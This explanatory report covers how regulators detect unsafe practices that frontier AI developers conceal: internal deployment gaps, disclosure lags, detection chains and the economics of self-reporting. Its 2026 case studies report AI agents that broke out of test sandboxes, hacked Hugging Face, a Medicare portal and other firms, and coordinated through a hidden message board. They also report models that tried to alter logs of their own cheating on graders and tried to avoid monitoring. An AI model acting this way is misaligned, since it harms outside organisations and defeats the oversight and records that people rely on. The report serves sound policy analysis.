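# How Regulators Detect Unsafe Practices That AI Companies Conceal

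## What can an AI company know that its regulator does not?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments have begun to regulate them out of concern that a model might help someone build a weapon or attack critical computer systems, or might escape its makers' control. California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, in September 2025, and New York enacted the RAISE Act that December. The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. All these laws rely heavily on what the companies choose to disclose, because the developers run the tests, keep the records and employ most of the people who can interpret them. This gap between what a company knows and what its regulator knows is called information asymmetry.

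Companies in every regulated industry know some things their regulators don't. A bank, for example, knows its borrowers better than any official does. But laws have narrowed this gap in industries other than AI. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data, and that drug companies must submit trial protocols and results before and during testing. California and New York ask AI developers for quarterly summaries of the risks of internal use, without the underlying test data.

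### What the developer sees first

While a model trains, the company's computers log the tasks it attempts, the reward it earns and often the written reasoning it produces. If the model has learnt to cheat on its tasks, the evidence will probably appear in these logs first. Staff also test whether the model can do things such as plan a cyberattack or help a novice with a pathogen. The company also sees its near misses, where one safeguard failed and luck or another safeguard prevented harm, and people outside the company have no occasion to hear about them.

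An AI company also hears objections from its own staff. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* summarises a November 2026 Axios report based on more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the summary, some employees at both companies wanted to stop training new models altogether, while others thought the problems could be fixed. Those sources are anonymous, but there is firmer evidence that developers hold this kind of criticism in writing. For an earlier review of a report on sabotage risk, Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, an unredacted draft critique by the company's own Alignment Stress-Testing Team.

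METR later had much longer access. It worked with Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026, and interviewed employees, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished between July and October. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

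The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at the public models could argue that AI progress had jumped once and otherwise kept the same pace. The internal models rule that out. A regulator that knew every public fact might therefore have misjudged the pace when deciding how soon to act.

### Models that never leave the company

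Kwon and Casper define internal deployment as making a system available for use only within the organisation that developed it. The model is past development and does real work, such as writing code or running experiments for its successor. It often has fewer restrictions than a public model. Staff may use a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request, and may let it read proprietary code or start new training runs.

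*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo, Sastry and colleagues, 2025) predicted that AI companies would use their most advanced systems internally first. Events in 2026 fit the prediction. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) reports OpenAI's acknowledgment that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in July's attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. *If it's not safe for the public* (Brinton) estimates from METR's chart that Anthropic's internal models led its public ones by an average of about five points on the company's capability index from late February to late September.

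AI companies' lead over their regulators may grow. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) argues that companies have a growing incentive to keep new models internal. Each release takes work on safeguards, legal review and product design that does not speed up research, while the reward for reaching the next model first keeps rising. This forecast is based on incentives and could be wrong if companies need the revenue from new releases more than Patel supposes.

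After a company releases a model to the public, users complain about it, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors run comparisons, whether or not the company wants them to. A model used only inside the company produces none of this evidence. Laws written for products on the market fit such models badly, and Kwon and Casper find three gaps, two of which concern scope and timing. SB 53 and RAISE both attach duties to a model that a developer uses "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. A company could also assess a model in January, retrain it daily through February and have a substantially different system by March, with no duty to disclose the changes if its own criteria class each one as minor.

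The remaining gap is circular. A regulator normally establishes that an activity falls within its jurisdiction, then compels disclosure, assesses compliance and enforces the law. With internal models, this process can fail at the first step. Whether the law applies depends on training compute, capabilities and use, but the regulator may have no power to compel those facts until it has shown that the law applies. Kwon and Casper's clearest example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that two US senators introduced in September 2025. It would let the Department of Energy request code, training data and model weights from any covered developer, but officials would first have to know which developers to ask. The bill's ban on non-compliant deployment would apply only when a model leaves the developer's custody. A company could break the law for years with an internal system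 unless an insider reported it or the company released the system.

When a law's coverage depends on a model's properties, a regulator may not know that the law applies to a hidden model. This is less of an obstacle to identifying the companies, because only a handful lead the field and every official can name them. New York's law also requires large developers to register. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would go further and have statutes cover large developers whatever models they run, so jurisdiction would not depend on a hidden model's properties. But a register of developers does not show which systems they run internally or how capable those systems are, and an official with a strong power to request documents still has to know what to request. In Europe, Andrš argues that the AI Act may reach models that a company never releases.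 Kwon and Casper read it in much the same way, though they call the key boundaries untested. Even on that reading, the detailed model reports are due only when the developer places a model on the market.

How much a regulator can learn depends heavily on the kind of authority it has. Rule-making sets general duties in advance. Enforcement starts from a suspected breach of a duty and, if the case succeeds, ends in a penalty or an order. Supervision is continuing oversight of particular companies. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills says it combines the power to gather information outside the normal investigatory process with discretion over how to use it. A bank supervisor, for example, can routinely read internal risk assessments, interview staff at all levels and require changes without first accusing anyone of wrongdoing. Wills would have legislatures forbid training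 above a compute threshold unless the developer submits to supervision, so that a company has to come forward before it has a model to hide. He grants that supervisors may become too deferential to the industry, use their discretion arbitrarily and become a target for hackers. In his longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he argues that governments should supervise only where no other form of regulation can do the job.

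### Concealment and ignorance

When a developer has a dangerous model and the regulator has received no warning, there are at least five possible reasons, and they call for different remedies.

The company may have knowingly made a false statement to the regulator. Whether it knew the statement was false matters, because companies also make mistakes. For example, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company's summary of a staff survey had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR called the issue significant, but a miscount alone is not evidence of an intent to deceive.

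Omission is harder to identify, since every sentence in the document may be true. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with a private version of the same report, which put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a figure above two was plausible. METR judged that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) nevertheless agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, while finding it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Calling this concealment would be a stretch, because the public wording matched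 the company's central estimate and Anthropic itself gave METR the private text. Even so, someone who read only the public version could miss a good deal without reading anything false.

When a company delays disclosure, the authority receives a true and complete account too late to use it. The disclosure lag is the time between an event, or the company's discovery of it, and notice to an authority or to those harmed. The law allows some lag, but the limit varies by statute. According to Kwon and Casper's comparison, SB 53 allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident and RAISE allows 72 hours, but both allow only 24 hours when death or serious injury is imminent. A company that waits five days to report an incident could therefore comply with SB 53 but violate RAISE.

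Enforced silence occurs when a contract or a threat stops someone from disclosing a risk they would otherwise report. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract between an AI developer and an outside evaluator that can bar the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. OpenAI replied that it does not seek approval over the full text of reports and that evaluators may disclose major redactions. Anthropic said that evaluators it has previously worked with decide what to publish. A ban on publication does not necessarily stop an evaluator from telling a regulator, and companies do have trade secrets to protect. Outsiders can still lose important evidence, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the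 evaluators found most informative. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would show other developers how to go faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions took place, so its readers at least know that evidence is missing.

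Finally, a company may not know about a risk because it did not look for it. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) warned in *Frontier AI Regulation* that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected. A developer that never runs the relevant test has no result to report or hide. Because concealment requires knowing about a risk, a law that punishes only concealment gives companies a reason to skip tests that might reveal one. The remedy is to require testing, since companies cannot disclose risks they have not found.

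To tell these conditions apart, an authority must find out what people in the company knew and when, which is also inside information.

### From signal to action

Several things must happen before a hidden risk is dealt with. There must be a signal, such as a log entry or a bad test result, and someone inside the company must recognise what it means. That knowledge must then reach an authority with power over the matter. Officials there must understand it, which takes technical skill that governments struggle to hire. Finally, they must act. Supervisors sometimes know of a problem and choose not to act, which is known as forbearance.

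Such knowledge can reach an authority through several routes, called detection channels. A company may report its own problem voluntarily, or because the law requires incident reports. An employee or contractor may come forward as a whistleblower. Officials may demand documents or inspect the company's systems. An auditor or an embedded evaluator (an outside assessor with continuing access inside the developer) may find the problem. Some risks may also leave traces that outsiders can detect without the company's help, even if nobody inside has recognised the problem.

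An invented case shows how losses build up along the chain. A developer lets an unreleased model run experiments overnight, and one night the model switches off a monitoring tool to finish sooner. The percentages below are also invented, and each is the chance that a step succeeds if all the earlier steps have.

| Step | In the example | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A signal exists | The tool logs its own shutdown | 90% | 90% |
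| Someone inside recognises it | An engineer sees more than a glitch | 70% | 63% |
| It leaves the company | The engineer or the company reports it | 50% | 32% |
| The right authority receives it | The report reaches the office in charge of AI incidents | 80% | 25% |
| The authority understands it | An official grasps why the shutdown matters | 70% | 18% |
| The authority acts | The office opens an inquiry | 70% | 12% |

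Although the weakest step succeeds half the time and the others do better, about seven in eight such events lead to no action. Three quarters of the events never reach the authority, so even if it understood and acted on every report, only 25% would lead to action. Raising the weakest step's success rate from 50% to 80% would bring the total to about 20% without any improvement in the authority.

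A second route out of the company raises the chance of an inquiry from 12% to only about 20%, assuming that it operates independently of the first and that information is as likely to leave and arrive by it. The chance falls short of double because both routes depend on the same engineer noticing and the same office responding. Repetition helps more. If ten such events happen in a year, each with an independent 12% chance of leading to an inquiry, the probability that at least one does is about 73%. But that figure assumes the events are independent, and all ten fail together if a single confidentiality clause stops every engineer from speaking or the company never switched on the logging.

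## How have unsafe practices at AI companies come to light so far?

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all acknowledged that their models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during tests. To learn how dangerous a model could be, developers switch off some of its safeguards and ask it to attack a simulated target inside a sandbox, an environment that should be isolated from real systems. The break-ins were unintended, but the unsafe practice was running powerful models in sandboxes that failed to contain them, while warning signs went unread or misunderstood for weeks. No regulator uncovered any of these cases. A victim noticed one within days, and the developers or their contractors found the others weeks or months after they happened.

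### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. (An agent is a model that carries out long tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser.) Hugging Face's monitoring software detected the intrusion first. The software uses a language model to tell real alarms from false ones. The company expelled the attacker, reported the break-in to law enforcement and told the public on 16 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the whole attack to an autonomous AI system, but the company did not yet know which model was behind it.

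Hugging Face had logged more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. When its staff submitted the logs to commercial frontier models for analysis, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff completed the analysis with an open-weight model on the company's own machines. An ordinary business would probably have discovered less, and might never have learnt that its attacker was an AI.

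OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. According to the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July about unusual activity in the company's research network, but nothing yet connected that activity to Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack, and reported that the name of an OpenAI server appeared in its own evidence. OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents' likely role that day and told the public on 21 July. OpenAI might have made the connection without help, since it had preserved the files containing the credentials, but Hugging Face's records confirmed the connection within hours.

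The August report also showed that OpenAI had seen signs of trouble about six and a half weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board through which agents in separate tests were communicating. The team also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and to the message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that an internal service had been compromised at administrator level. They took it offline, made repairs and reported a flaw to the software's maker, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Agents regained internet access the next day, and the attack began on 11 July.

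OpenAI appears to have been slow to recognize the problem. Staff saw the signals but treated them as software faults, and the information did not spread within the company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders who handled the July response did not know about the message board or what communication between the agents meant. The company concedes that, with hindsight, some signals could have triggered an earlier response. Nothing in its account suggests that anyone hid the warnings from managers, or that managers hid them from the authorities.

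The account is OpenAI's own, however. OpenAI asked METR and the research group Redwood Research to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their independent 91-page study therefore could not test the company's explanation of what its staff understood in May and June, when the earliest warnings appeared. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but OpenAI had retained it to assist the company's lawyers. State officials may yet learn more. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, a month after the company disclosed the attack, and that other attorneys general asked it to preserve documents.

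OpenAI's investigators also found that models had sometimes tried to erase or alter records of their own cheating. The company says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors read. It also says nearly all of them were aimed at automated graders, and that it saw little sign of attempts to mislead human reviewers. Even so, logs are weaker evidence of what a system did if the system has tried to edit them.

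### The Australian Medicare portal

Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems itself, but Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, learned of one from an email. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending for an internal evaluation got into a Medicare statistics portal and read both public and non-public files. The portal held aggregate figures, and OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor".

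OpenAI discovered the intrusion only later, during the wider search of old runs that followed the Hugging Face attack. Its security team had written it up by 12 August, and the email to Services Australia arrived on 10 September. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from 18 June, the US date of the agent's intrusion. Counting from the Australian date gives 83 days.

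Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out what happened next by the hour, using emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. OpenAI had written to an address that takes security tips from the public, and agency staff did not see the message until their daily sweep on the afternoon of 11 September. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September. That same afternoon, a ministerial aide asked whether anyone had told Australia's AI Safety Institute, and the answer was no. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September.

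Those dates show that 97 days passed between the intrusion and the announcement. For up to 54 of them, nobody seems to have known about the intrusion. For at least 29 days after that, OpenAI knew and the government did not, and the government had the email for the last 14. OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A government whose server has an open flaw needs a warning before the inquiry is finished, and OpenAI had told Hugging Face within a day of finding the connection, although it does take time to search what the company describes as billions of runs. Albanese said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company's protocols had fallen short.

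On the record so far, OpenAI was late to disclose the incident but did not deceive anyone. The email said that a model had got into the server and listed what the model had read, and OpenAI offered a briefing. But on 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models, and its six example incidents did not appear to include the Medicare case. Tom's Hardware notes that the framework puts cases affecting outsiders on a slower track for security reasons. The government was also in no hurry to publicise the case, and the agency's information security chief wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing without mutual consent.

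### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began on 23 July, reviewed 141,006 test runs and by the next day had identified six in which its models had gained unauthorised access to a total of three organisations. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company and its testing contractor, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about whether the test machines could reach the internet. The models' instructions stated that the machines had no internet access.

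Anthropic sent notices to all three organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything. In one incident, a model uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and the registry's security system automatically removed it about an hour later. But nobody traced the package to an AI company until Anthropic later read its own transcripts.

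Anthropic acknowledges that it did not know about the break-ins because it had not looked closely enough at transcripts it already had. It acted quickly once it examined them. The company regards the episode mainly as an operational failure. It says its newest model stopped when it recognised that the target was real, but admits that an older model continued.

Meta also disclosed an incident between late July and late August. Axios mentions it only briefly, as a case of a model hacking real systems during testing before release, and gives too little detail to show whether Meta was slow to notice the incident or to disclose it.

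Google's models broke into three companies in May, again during tests that Irregular ran. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that Irregular told Google in late July, after the news about Hugging Face. The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test* reports that Google said it detected the incidents itself in July. By both accounts, Google knew by the end of July. It made no public statement until 18 September, when it confirmed the break-ins in response to questions from the *Wall Street Journal*.

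Google's case comes closest to concealment because the company chose not to disclose it publicly. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports Google's view that the hacks did not require public disclosure. Google said that the model had stopped by itself and done no damage, and compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which researchers find security flaws and report them privately to the owner. It also said that it had informed the three businesses and federal authorities. If it did so promptly, officials lost nothing by the public silence, but neither Gulf News nor Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* gives a date for those notices. The public had a false picture in the meantime, since Google had been one of the few AI developers without an admitted lapse, as Sabin's *Google is the latest AI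 lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) observed.

In one case, officials saw the evidence first-hand because they ran the test, so they did not have to wait for a developer to report it. On 28 July, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models but does not regulate their makers, found that agents in one of its evaluations had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) counts 19 such actions by models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute published its findings on 4 August. Digital Trends' *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI were caught breaking the rules again* adds that the institute had deliberately given the models internet access but never told them to target anyone real.

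### How long each case took

The table below measures each lag from the first day of the event. Where only the month is known, it gives the shortest and longest possible lag. The Medicare dates are Australian.

| | OpenAI: Hugging Face | OpenAI: Medicare portal | Anthropic: three organisations | Google: three companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 11–13 July | 19 June | April onwards | May |
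| First known internal signal | Late May | By 12 August | 23 July | July |
| Company recognises it | 20 July | By 12 August | 24 July | By late July |
| Notice to those harmed | 20 July | 10 September | 27 July | Date unknown |
| Publication | 16 July (victim), 21 July (OpenAI) | 24 September (government) | 30 July | 18 September |
| Who discovered it | Hugging Face | OpenAI, searching old runs | Anthropic, searching old runs | Irregular or Google |
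| Event to recognition | 9 days | Up to 54 days | 85–114 days | About 50–90 days |
| Recognition to notice | Same day | At least 29 days | 3 days | Unknown |
| Event to publication | 5 days (victim), 10 days (OpenAI) | 97 days | 91–120 days | 110–140 days |

In the Anthropic case, nearly all the delay came before the company understood what had happened. Anthropic then took three days to send its notices, so a legal deadline starting at discovery would have changed little. A rule about how soon developers must read their test logs might have saved months. In the Medicare case, by contrast, a deadline of a few days after OpenAI's discovery would have removed most of the 29 days before Services Australia also knew.

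The lag was shortest in the case of Hugging Face, a capable victim because it is an AI company with AI-assisted monitoring. But victims can't be relied on to raise the alarm. Services Australia and the two organisations that Anthropic reached all had to hear from the developer.

These four discoveries are connected. Anthropic says that OpenAI's disclosure prompted its review, and OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion in a search that began with the Hugging Face incident. Irregular's message to Google also followed the Hugging Face news, though the timing alone doesn't prove a causal link. Much of what the world learned about unsafe testing in 2026 may therefore trace back to one alarm at Hugging Face. If the agents had chosen a less watchful target, OpenAI's own alert of 19 July might still have led to the other discoveries, but it came six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

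### The reported backlog

The known cases may be a small part of what the companies are now examining. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which frontier models had done things that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Her unnamed sources said that these included sandbox escapes and attempts to avoid monitoring, that many were not yet public, and that the total could grow much larger.

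The number includes failed attempts as well as successful ones, and some of the incidents come from exercises in which staff were trying to make a model misbehave. Most are not known to have harmed anyone. The companies also run a very large number of tests. If a model misbehaved in one run in fifty, a million runs would yield 20,000 incidents, and most might be trivial. Anthropic's July review found a serious break-in in about one run in 23,500. A regulator that received every flagged run would have to separate the serious incidents from the trivial ones, as the companies do, but with fewer people able to do it.

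A backlog of unsorted logs is not in itself concealment, and Anthropic does publish some rates of misbehaviour. It reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5% of runs, in tests designed so that escaping was the only way to solve the task. But nobody, inside or outside the company, can yet tell which of the unexamined incidents matter.

OpenAI learned of more incidents as its review continued. In late July CTech, relaying Reuters, cited sources who said the review had found others. One source said no agent in those cases was believed to have left OpenAI's network. By 12 August the company had recorded the Medicare intrusion. In late September it disclosed that agents had put 53 images from ChatGPT users online. Mother Jones reports that the company also said agents had interacted in unexpected ways with US government websites, including two belonging to the Securities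 and Exchange Commission. OpenAI did not regard these contacts as breaches. Altman admitted that the review had been slower than the company would have liked, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. According to Mills's sources, some people at OpenAI saw the Hugging Face attack as a one-off and expected later disclosures to be less severe, because controls had improved and the testing behind the attack had been unusual. Other executives and safety researchers had limited confidence that companies could prevent all such behaviour.

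### Cases that never surfaced

This record includes only cases that came to light, and they are unlikely to be typical. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* raised this problem in July, the same week OpenAI disclosed an attack that California's law did not require it to report. At that point, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures. KQED warned that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and Chinese developers did not mean that they had had no incidents. Within two months, Meta and Google had both admitted to incidents, and Google's had happened in May, before the warning.

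Counting incidents by company can also mislead. Suppose two developers each have ten serious incidents in a year. One reads all its logs and publishes eight of the incidents, while the other reads none of its logs and only one of its incidents becomes public, because a victim happens to notice it. The careless developer would look eight times as safe. OpenAI and Anthropic dominate the 2026 record partly because both searched their old runs and published some of what they found.

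The lags in the table probably understate how long incidents generally stay hidden. An incident from May 2026 that takes a year to surface will not be public until May 2027, so the record at the end of 2026 contains only the quicker discoveries.

All the cases in the table involve a model entering someone else's computers, which leaves traces outside the developer and gives the victim a reason to complain. A developer that skipped a safety test, or overstated a safeguard's strength in a report, would leave no such traces. The 2026 record is almost no help in estimating how often developers do these things.

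## When does a company gain by reporting its own problem?

Anthropic announced its models' break-ins within a week of finding them, while Google waited until September to confirm similar ones. Economists have studied choices like these since the early 1980s, mostly in cases where sellers know more about a product than buyers do. Their work shows that a company can gain from candour even without a regulator, but only under conditions that AI developers rarely meet.

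### How silence can give a company away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of closed boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If the label reads "at least six", buyers conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven and charged more. If there is no label, they assume the box is empty. The seller therefore gains nothing by being vague, and writes the true number on the label. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, likewise found that buyers assume any information a salesman withholds is unfavourable.

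Economists call this process unravelling. Suppose five AI developers have tested the same safeguard and scored 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. If all of them stay silent, outsiders assume each scored the average, 50, so the developers with 90 and 70 gain by publishing. The average of the other three is 30, so the developer with 50 publishes too. That lowers the average to 20, and the developer with 30 publishes. Only the developer with 10 is still silent, and outsiders can infer its score.

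Grossman's unravelling argument assumes that statements are true and cost nothing to make or check. If that held for AI safety, a regulator could punish lies, treat silence as an admission and do little else. However, Brundage (2026) concludes that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate. A developer that can't prove its good score gains little by publishing it, and one with a bad score can publish something vague that sounds just as good. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that AI firms can have an incentive to supply cues of trustworthiness instead of information users can verify.

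For silence to count against a company, outsiders must also know there is something to ask about. *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) shows in a model that a firm is less likely to disclose a product's harmful effects when more of its customers are unaware that such effects might exist. A regulator that has never heard of an internal AI model will not treat the company's silence about it as a sign of a problem.

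### The benefit of the doubt

Even an alert regulator may not know whether a silent company has anything to report. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines why managers withhold forecasts that would move the share price but would not help competitors. Lecture notes from Duke University (2025) summarise the explanation as the "benefit of doubt". Outsiders can't assume the worst about a silent manager, who may have no news, so some managers with bad news stay silent too.

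The size of the effect depends on how many companies have looked. Suppose safeguard scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, but only half of developers have run the test. Call the cut-off score x, below which a tested developer stays silent. The silent group then contains the untested half, whose average would be 50, and the tested developers below x, whose average is x/2. A developer exactly at the cut-off must do equally well either way, so x has to equal the average of the whole silent group:

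x = (0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (x/100) × (x/2)) / (0.5 + 0.5 × x/100)

The cut-off score is about 41, and every tested developer that scored below it does not disclose its score. If outsiders know that 90% of developers have run the test, the cut-off falls to about 24.

Searching a company's own records may not settle the doubt. *Deviant Machines* (2026) notes that Anthropic's first scan missed one of four incidents.

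Disclosure can also hurt a company, because it may help competitors or invite lawsuits. In the model in *Verrecchia (1983)*, managers always have news but lose something by releasing it, so they withhold whatever falls below a threshold. If every developer has taken a safeguard test, and publishing the score does as much harm as losing 10 points, developers who score below 20 stay silent. Outsiders assume that the silent developers scored 10 on average, which is also what a developer scoring 20 would have left after publishing.

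AI companies' disclosures fit this pattern. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that companies shared less about their models' risks than about their capabilities, and that only four of 13 both evaluated risks before release and reported the results at release. The index suggests this may be because good capability scores help sell a model, while reported risks could increase liability. An outsider can't easily tell which of the other nine companies had no results and which withheld them.

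Disclosure costs can differ between companies in ways outsiders don't see, and some companies may benefit from releasing bad news. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that uncertainty about these costs can itself lead firms to disclose unfavourable news systematically. A company that reports its own failure may therefore be acting in its own interest.

### The expected cost of hiding

If silence doesn't harm a company's standing, an authority has to deter it in some other way. Let g be what the company gains by hiding a problem, p the probability that the authority finds out, and F the penalty if it does. The company is better off hiding the problem when g is greater than p × F. With a 20% chance of detection and a fine of 100, that is true whenever the gain exceeds 20.

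The idea that companies disclose a problem only when they expect to gain is a simplification, since some obey the law out of principle or habit. *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose* (Dye, 2013) nevertheless assumes that firms weigh what they would gain even when the law requires them to disclose.

A less serious problem can be harder to deter than a worse one if it is less likely to be detected. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) models operators of AI agents who may misreport to their insurers, and finds that the penalty needed to deter a lie depends on the gain from it divided by the chance of detection. A lie worth 50 to the operator that the insurer catches half the time requires a penalty of 100, while a lie worth 10 that it catches 2% of the time requires 500.

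Repeated checks raise the chance of detection. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an auditor who examines 8 of a company's 20 controls each year and recognises a defect in an examined control 80% of the time. The chance of catching a particular defect is 32% in one audit and about 69% over three. The 69% figure assumes the audits are independent, which is optimistic if the company hides the defect the same way every year.

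### A discount for coming forward

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) adds self-reporting to the standard model of law enforcement. A company that has already broken a rule can report it and pay a reduced fine for certain, or stay silent and risk the full fine. It reports if the reduced fine is no higher than the full fine multiplied by the probability of detection. If that probability is 20% and the full fine is 100, the reduced fine must be no more than 20. A risk-averse company would pay a little more than that to avoid the uncertainty.

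Cutting the fine from 100 to 20 for companies that report themselves hardly weakens deterrence, because a company deciding whether to break the rule expects to pay 20 either way. If it keeps quiet, it has a one-in-five chance of paying 100. Kaplow and Shavell identify two advantages of the lower fine: the authority saves the cost of detecting those that report, and companies face a certain penalty instead of the risk of a larger one.

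A discount for self-reporting can build on the deterrence that detection provides, but it can't replace detection. If the chance of detection falls to 2%, companies won't report unless the reduced fine is 2 or less. An authority that still asks for 20 will receive no reports. If it lowers the reduced fine to 2, companies will report, but one that gains 10 by breaking the rule can break it, confess, pay 2 and keep 8. Restoring an expected penalty of 20 would take a full fine of 1,000.

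A company that confesses can also lose money through lost customers and lawsuits. Suppose this further loss is L, and is the same however the problem becomes known. The company then reports only if r + L is no higher than p × (F + L), so r can be at most p × F − (1 − p) × L. With a 20% chance of detection and a full fine of 100, a loss of 10 lowers the highest fine at which the company would still report from 20 to 12. A loss of 25 lowers it to zero, and with any larger loss the company would stay silent even if offered a complete amnesty. With a 2% chance of detection, a loss of just over 2 is enough to keep it silent despite an amnesty.

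This arithmetic supports calls for safe harbours, which protect companies that report from some of the legal consequences. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) warned that without such protection, companies may have strong reasons to suppress information about risks. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, argues that information sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear penalties, liability or competitive harm. Its reasoning holds, although its members would benefit from lenient treatment. However, a blanket amnesty also removes the penalty for the underlying conduct, so a developer could take a risk knowing that it would avoid punishment by reporting promptly.

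Aviation regulators have tried to protect those who report problems without excusing everything. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) describes EU aviation rules that combine mandatory and voluntary reporting with non-punitive treatment and require officials to remove identifying details. Frontier AI developers would be harder to keep anonymous because there are so few that a description of a model might identify its maker. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that reporting may work better for risks that all the reporters want reported. Such risks would probably include a flaw in security software that every developer uses, but not one developer having worse safeguards than its rivals.

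### Why a higher fine may mean fewer inspections

So far the chance of detection has been a fixed number, but it depends on how often the regulator inspects, and a regulator with a limited budget inspects where it expects to find violations. Game theorists study this as an inspection game. In the invented example below, a violation earns the company 20, and the fine is 100 if the regulator inspects. An inspection costs the regulator 5 and always uncovers a violation in time to prevent the harm. A missed violation does 50 in harm to the public, which the regulator counts as its own loss.

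| | Regulator inspects | Regulator does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Company violates | Company −80, regulator −5 | Company +20, regulator −50 |
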